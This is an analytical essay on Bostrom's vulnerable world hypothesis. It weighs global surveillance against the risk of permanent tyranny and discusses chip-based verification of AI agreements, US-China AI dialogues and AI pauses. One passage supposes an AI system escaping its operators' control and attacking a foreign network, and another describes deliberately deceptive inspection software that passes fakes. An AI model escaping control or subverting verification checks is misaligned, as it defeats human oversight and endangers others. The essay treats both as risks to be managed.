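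Bostrom replies that all such measures cover only some cases. He calls restricting materials a great way to reduce some kinds of threat, but it would be useless if the materials were already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his easy nukes scenario. A careful laboratory likewise achieves little if less careful ones come after it. In his view, only strong preventive policing and strong global governance together would protect against most of the dangerous technologies that might be invented.

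He is right that nobody can prepare a specific defence against an unknown invention. But the measures he considers partial happen to suit the dangers people now worry about most, because engineered viruses are made from DNA and many would spread through the air, and advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips. The case for a general remedy depends largely on how likely something like easy nukes is, which nobody knows.

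### Checking what the chips are doing

People are now trying to design an agreement between rivals on AI. Calls to pace its development, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, face the usual difficulty that a country or company that slows down alone may give the lead to another. An agreement would have to limit something inspectors can measure, and in most proposals that is computing power.

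Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about a million billion operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of these chips working for a hundred days. They would need roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, enough for tens of thousands of homes, which is hard to hide. Someone trying to train the same model secretly on a hundred chips would need about 79 years.

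In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check on one another. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the six were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But much of the technology does not exist yet or has had no serious testing.

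Inspectors might check the chips' records by repeating a random sample of the recorded work and comparing the results. If a government had falsified 2 per cent of the records, 200 such checks would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The checks would not cover chips that had no records, so inspectors would also have to count chips as they left the factory and look for undeclared data centres.

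The rivals must also trust the inspection software. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest based on an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. Under the treaty, a program would compare each object presented for dismantling with a genuine warhead. Contestants had to write a version that looked correct to expert readers but secretly accepted fakes. The winning entry changed how much of the measurement the program analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A government could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

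### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any such agreement, held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they began a new dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping and President Trump agreed to continue it when Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

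US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced AI models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

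Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

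The new understanding is also vaguer. It appears in none of the written statements that followed the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Verification would be very difficult because an attack a person approved may look exactly like one a machine began by itself. Each government must therefore take the other's word, as signatories of the Biological Weapons Convention did.

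The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and attacked a foreign network, a quick explanation could stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel doesn't limit what either side may build, and Trump's position on limits is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a report that he said both leaders want regulations. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week.

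### Would an indefinite pause need a world government?

Some people want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI until it is safe, however long that takes. One objection is that an indefinite pause would need something like a world government. Every capable country would have to join, since any that refused could take the lead. The pause would also become harder to enforce each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

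Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 160 after five years and one after ten. Inspectors who had started with a few hundred data centres would have to search offices, and eventually homes. Some people support a pause partly because they fear that AI could make tyranny permanent, but enforcing the pause this way would mean building much of what such a tyranny would need.

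A supporter of a pause can answer that it would slow research into training models with less computing power. If the computing power needed halved only every four years, training the same model would still take about 5,100 chips after ten years. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, propose such a pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would limit the scale of training, track chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Banning this research would make the pause easier to enforce in data centres, but governments would have to police what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

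Scher and colleagues would also rely on a coalition led by the United States and China instead of a world government. If each could still leave and rearm, the coalition would be closer to Deudney's mutual restraint than to a singleton. But countries outside the coalition might see little difference, because the two powers would have to force them to comply.

The objection is much weaker against a pause of limited length. On the faster estimate, inspectors would still be looking for groups of about 160 chips after five years, which is difficult but doesn't require a camera in every home. Bostrom thinks even a little extra time can be worth having, and people could use it to work on alignment or build defences. The two governments would still have to agree on when to end the pause, and the one that was further behind would have a reason to say that AI was not yet safe.

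## How do the risks of tyranny and of devastation weigh against each other?

If inspections, defences and pauses do not remove enough of the danger, people would have to decide whether a world authority with strong surveillance powers is worth the risk of permanent tyranny. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he told Chris Anderson, the head of TED, that surveillance and global governance carry "massive risks". Many readers nonetheless assume that he favours such an authority. *Cherwell* gave the same impression in its headline about his April 2019 TED talk, "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor".

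### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a "pro tanto reason" for stronger preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that other reasons can outweigh. He mentions other benefits, such as fewer wars, more trade and perhaps more help for the world's poor. He also mentions that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He does not try to add these up or give an overall verdict.

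For now, he suggests starting with limited measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment, checking staff backgrounds and protecting whistleblowers. He still thinks that only fundamental changes may protect against black balls in general.

Bostrom writes in his summary for policymakers that general protection against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention appears. He is describing what protection would require without judging whether it would be worth it, though people understandably read this as a recommendation.

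### Caplan, Armstrong and Tabarrok

Caplan thinks the remedy may be worse than the danger. On Econlib, he describes a scenario in which exaggerated fears of doomsday lead to a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He concludes from history that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He says many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century gradually became rich, while many that waged "total war" on it stopped growing or starved.

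That lesson suits problems that ease with time, as poverty does in a growing economy. A black ball by definition destroys a civilization that does nothing about it, so Caplan's advice is good only if black balls are rare or don't exist. He seems to believe this, since nuclear war was the only catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's book that gave him pause.

In *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a singleton would make nuclear war less likely, allow a single strategy against pandemics, and make workable rules for AI and synthetic biology at least conceivable. But a stable world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that either destroys humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. He would therefore compare the fall in other existential risks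 with the added risk of tyranny. To avoid arguments about ideal governments, he calls a singleton acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today.

Armstrong doesn't estimate either risk, but his first impression of history is more hopeful than Caplan's. He thinks dictatorships are not very stable, that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. He admits that this impression is informal and that there is no good historical example of a large, recent democracy with no outside world. One of his readers questioned the benefits of a world government, arguing that it would still face rebellions, ethnic conflict and terrorism, and that wars between states might become wars between factions.

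In "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World", Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would plausibly increase the risk of catastrophe. Such a state could do its job only by staying in power, so it would suppress opponents and hold back any technology that might strengthen them, including useful defences. It would also want the most powerful weapons for itself, so it would look for black balls. Governments also do not always solve the problems they are able to solve. States could end wasteful farm and fuel subsidies within their own borders today, but the groups that profit from the subsidies keep them in place.

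Tabarrok would rather speed up technology on many fronts. He imagines an urn with one black ball and one antidote. Someone who draws them one at a time has an even chance of getting the black ball first, but drawing both at once guarantees having the antidote. Readers objected that a defence takes time to put into use after it is invented. If a virus could spread around the world in 60 days and its vaccine took 200 days to make and distribute, inventing both on the same day would not help much.

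Tabarrok's argument about incentives is more persuasive, though it applies best to a permanent state with total powers. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent a few extreme acts. Tabarrok replies that such powers would be very hard to take back once granted.

Bostrom accepts that either remedy could in theory make the world more vulnerable. He describes how tyranny itself could cause devastation, since rulers with AI police and robot workers could kill a large part of their populations without fear of revolt or economic collapse. He adds that these machines would usually give rulers less reason to kill, because rulers who have them could stay in power without killing and could afford to keep everyone comfortable.

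### When the system pays

A simple comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the chance of devastation over some period if nobody builds the system.
- r is the fraction of that risk that the system removes.
- D is the loss if devastation happens.
- q is the amount that the system adds to the chance of permanent tyranny over the same period.
- T is the loss if permanent tyranny happens.

Building the system pays when

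r × p × D > q × T

Suppose the risk of devastation is 10 per cent, and the system removes 80 per cent of it but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The risk of devastation then falls by 8 percentage points, so the system is worth adopting only if permanent tyranny is less than 1.6 times (8 ÷ 5) as bad as devastation. The table shows the result for other assumptions.

| Risk of devastation | Fraction removed | Added risk of tyranny | The system pays if tyranny is less than |
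|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5 points | 1.6 times as bad |
| 10% | 80% | 1 point | 8 times as bad |
| 10% | 40% | 5 points | 0.8 times as bad |
| 1% | 80% | 5 points | 0.16 times as bad |

Nobody knows the true values. If Tabarrok is right, the system raises the risk of devastation, so r is negative and building it is never worthwhile. In a milder version of his view, the state's own weapons and mistakes might add 3 points to that risk. The net reduction would then be 5 points instead of 8, and the limit would fall from 1.6 to 1.

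Caplan estimates that reducing the world to one country would raise the risk of lasting tyranny over the next thousand years from almost nothing to 25 per cent, so the risk of devastation must be measured over a thousand years too. If that risk is 10 per cent per century, it is 65 per cent over the whole period. A system that removed 80 per cent of each century's risk would lower this to 18 per cent, a reduction of 47 points, and would be worth having if tyranny were less than 1.9 times as bad as devastation. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, tyranny would have to be less than 0.3 times as bad. Someone could therefore accept Caplan's estimates and still favour a world government if they thought future inventions were dangerous enough.

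The formula leaves out harms that the system would cause even if it never led to tyranny. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively concludes that worldwide surveillance would probably do more harm than good. It argues that the harm would be serious even if the system worked extremely well, well-meaning people ran it and the public had agreed to it democratically. People need privacy to form new ideas, the essay argues, citing the legal scholar Neil Richards. Surveillance might also make trust less valuable, because trusting someone means less when a camera is watching them.

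These harms are certain, so even small ones matter. If they amounted to 5 per cent of the loss from devastation, they would cancel 5 of the 8 points. The system would then be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than 0.6 times as bad as devastation. According to the essay, a system that seemed to work would also make people neglect their other defences, so any attack it missed would do more damage.

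Armstrong points out that a safeguard changes the decision to build only if it brings the added risk of tyranny below the limit. If tyranny and devastation are equally bad, the system is worth building as long as it adds less than 8 points to the risk of tyranny. Reducing the added risk from 10 points to 5 would therefore change the decision, but reducing it from 5 to 2 would only improve a system that was already worth building. For this reason, Armstrong would put off debates about particular safeguards, such as complete government transparency, until researchers have some idea of both risks.

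### Disasters that end and disasters that don't

Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which civilization could recover. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people by most estimates, and Europe's population recovered within about two centuries. Lock-in is permanent by definition. The figure of 1.6 therefore compares a harm that may be temporary with a permanent one, and this difference matters more than any of the probabilities.

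Suppose that humanity would otherwise have a million good years ahead. A disaster that takes a thousand years to recover from would destroy at most 0.1 per cent of that future's value. A permanent tyranny that makes life half as good would destroy 50 per cent, which is 500 times as much. On these assumptions, the system is a very bad way to guard against such disasters.

Bostrom also defines a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the default outcome is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. This changes the comparison again, because extinction would eliminate the whole future. The next table gives losses as a share of the future's value, again assuming that the system removes 80 per cent of the risk and adds 5 points of tyranny risk.

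| What the system prevents | Risk without the system | Average loss prevented | Average loss from tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster lasting 1,000 years | 10% | 0.008% | 2.5% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Extinction | 10% | 8% | 2.5% |

The system becomes worthwhile when the risk of extinction is above about 3 per cent. If that risk were 10 per cent, the limit would again be 1.6, but now permanent tyranny would have to be 1.6 times as bad as extinction to outweigh the system's benefit. This is possible only if life under the tyranny would be worse than no life at all.

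The line between temporary and permanent harm may be less clear in practice. If one devastating disaster in ten led to permanent collapse, a 10 per cent risk of devastation would include a 1 per cent risk of permanent loss, about as bad as the second row of the table. Tyranny might also end. If it fell after a thousand years, only 0.05 per cent of the future would be lost, half as much as in the first row's disaster, and the surveillance system would do more good than harm after all. People who doubt that AI could hold a regime's goals fixed for ever therefore have less reason to reject surveillance.

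### Build early, keep it switched off, or wait

Someone who thinks the system may be necessary could still prefer to build it later. Bostrom gives three arguments against waiting. The first is that the warning may come too late. International agreements can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. He imagines a laboratory publishing an article one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Sometimes there may be no useful warning, because people deny the danger or governments can't explain it without spreading the dangerous idea.

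The best reply is that waiting keeps more options open, because people can still build the system later but cannot undo a locked-in tyranny. Suppose the 10 per cent risk of devastation is spread evenly over a century. Waiting ten years gives up 0.8 percentage points of protection. If researchers use that time to reduce the added risk of tyranny from 5 points to 4, waiting is better if tyranny is more than 0.8 times as bad as devastation. But if half the century's danger falls in the next ten years, waiting gives up 4 points and is better only if tyranny is more than four times as bad.

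People who wait also need to know when to stop, and they could agree on warning signs in advance, such as a laboratory trial in which a quarter of untrained people complete the main steps of making a virus. Such signs would not help against an invention that nobody had thought of. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that there was any general cure for the dangers of technology and put his hope in "day-to-day judgment".

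Second, Bostrom argues that governments could build the system in advance and keep it on standby. He accepts that this would still make oppression more likely, but thinks the protection might be worth it.

A standby system would give no protection against an attack that came without warning. Its software would also have been little tested at telling plotters from innocent people. If it removed 6 points of devastation risk instead of 8, it would be a better trade-off than a running system only if keeping it off cut the added risk of tyranny by more than a quarter. Keeping it off might not cut the risk that much, since a usurper could switch it on. Governments could instead keep plans, trained staff and draft treaties ready without installing cameras. These would take longer to put into action but would leave a usurper much less to seize.

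The third argument is that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one later. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a future attack will lead to a hasty surveillance programme, and a one-in-five chance that such a programme would end in permanent tyranny. The risk of tyranny without a calm project is then 6 per cent, so a calm project with a 5 per cent risk would reduce it. If the chance of a hasty programme is only 20 per cent, the risk without a calm project is 4 per cent, and the same project would increase it.

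Armstrong's impression that regimes tend to get worse after violent changes supports Bostrom here. But his argument works only if the calm project replaces the hasty one. After an attack, a frightened government might keep the cameras and remove the safeguards, much as the United States loosened its surveillance rules in 2001, and the calm project would then have made the hasty one easier. People could get some of the same benefit by designing and testing safeguards now without building the full system.

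### Future people, liberty and suffering

The comparison also depends on whose losses count. If only people alive today matter, a disaster that kills 15 per cent of them destroys about 15 per cent of the total value of their remaining lives. A tyranny would affect all of them, so with the limit at 1.6, the system is worthwhile if tyranny would destroy less than 24 per cent of the value of each person's remaining life (1.6 × 15). The true percentage would be somewhat higher, because devastation would also harm the survivors. On this view, it makes no difference whether the tyranny lasts for a century or a million years.

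If future people count equally, temporary disasters matter much less, while extinction and permanent tyranny both matter enormously. Concern for the future therefore favours whichever policy leaves the smaller total risk of permanent loss, which may or may not be surveillance. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview available by February 2026, Bostrom said he had never argued for counting future people equally, only that anyone who does so should make existential risk their first priority.

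Someone who values liberty for its own sake will count its loss as a harm from the day the system starts, whether or not tyranny follows. Someone who thinks of liberty as a right may refuse to weigh the two risks at all, and hold that governments must not imprison a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter, even if this would save lives. Few people would hold to this however many lives were at stake. Devastation would not leave people free either, since even the optimistic version of Bostrom's easy nukes story ends with police raids and paid informers.

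People who care most about preventing suffering may fear tyranny more than extinction, because a cruel regime that lasted a million years could cause far more suffering than a disaster that killed everyone. They might think tyranny more than 1.6 times as bad as extinction and so refuse the system even in the last row of the table. But they would also have to consider the suffering that a good singleton could prevent, such as that of the drudges in Bostrom's scenario of unlimited competition.

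### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have said more about how a world authority might arise than about whether it would be worth the risk. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two routes to a global government during very fast technological change. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree on stronger global governance to manage the change and avoid a race. The second route probably carries less risk of tyranny, because several parties would have a say in the constitution.

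*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence would probably go very wrong. But it leaves open how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism, and how little intervention in other countries, such as AI surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable.

Bostrom has recently written about a related choice, when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

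(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x is below about 97 per cent. Hardly anyone who gave equal weight to future people would accept such a risk. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, though he told Gulan Media that it might favour "a somewhat more patient approach". Many of his models recommend moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

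In the same interview, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable to destruction. He named totalitarian rule as one way people might misuse AI. When asked whether it was more dangerous for states to coordinate too slowly or to coordinate in ways that entrench power, he guessed that more cooperation would be better. He suggested that Chinese investors could buy shares in American AI companies and Americans in Chinese ones, so that each country would gain from the other's success. Such investment would add little to the risk of a world tyranny, since neither government would gain control of the other's police, but it would not stop a lone attacker.
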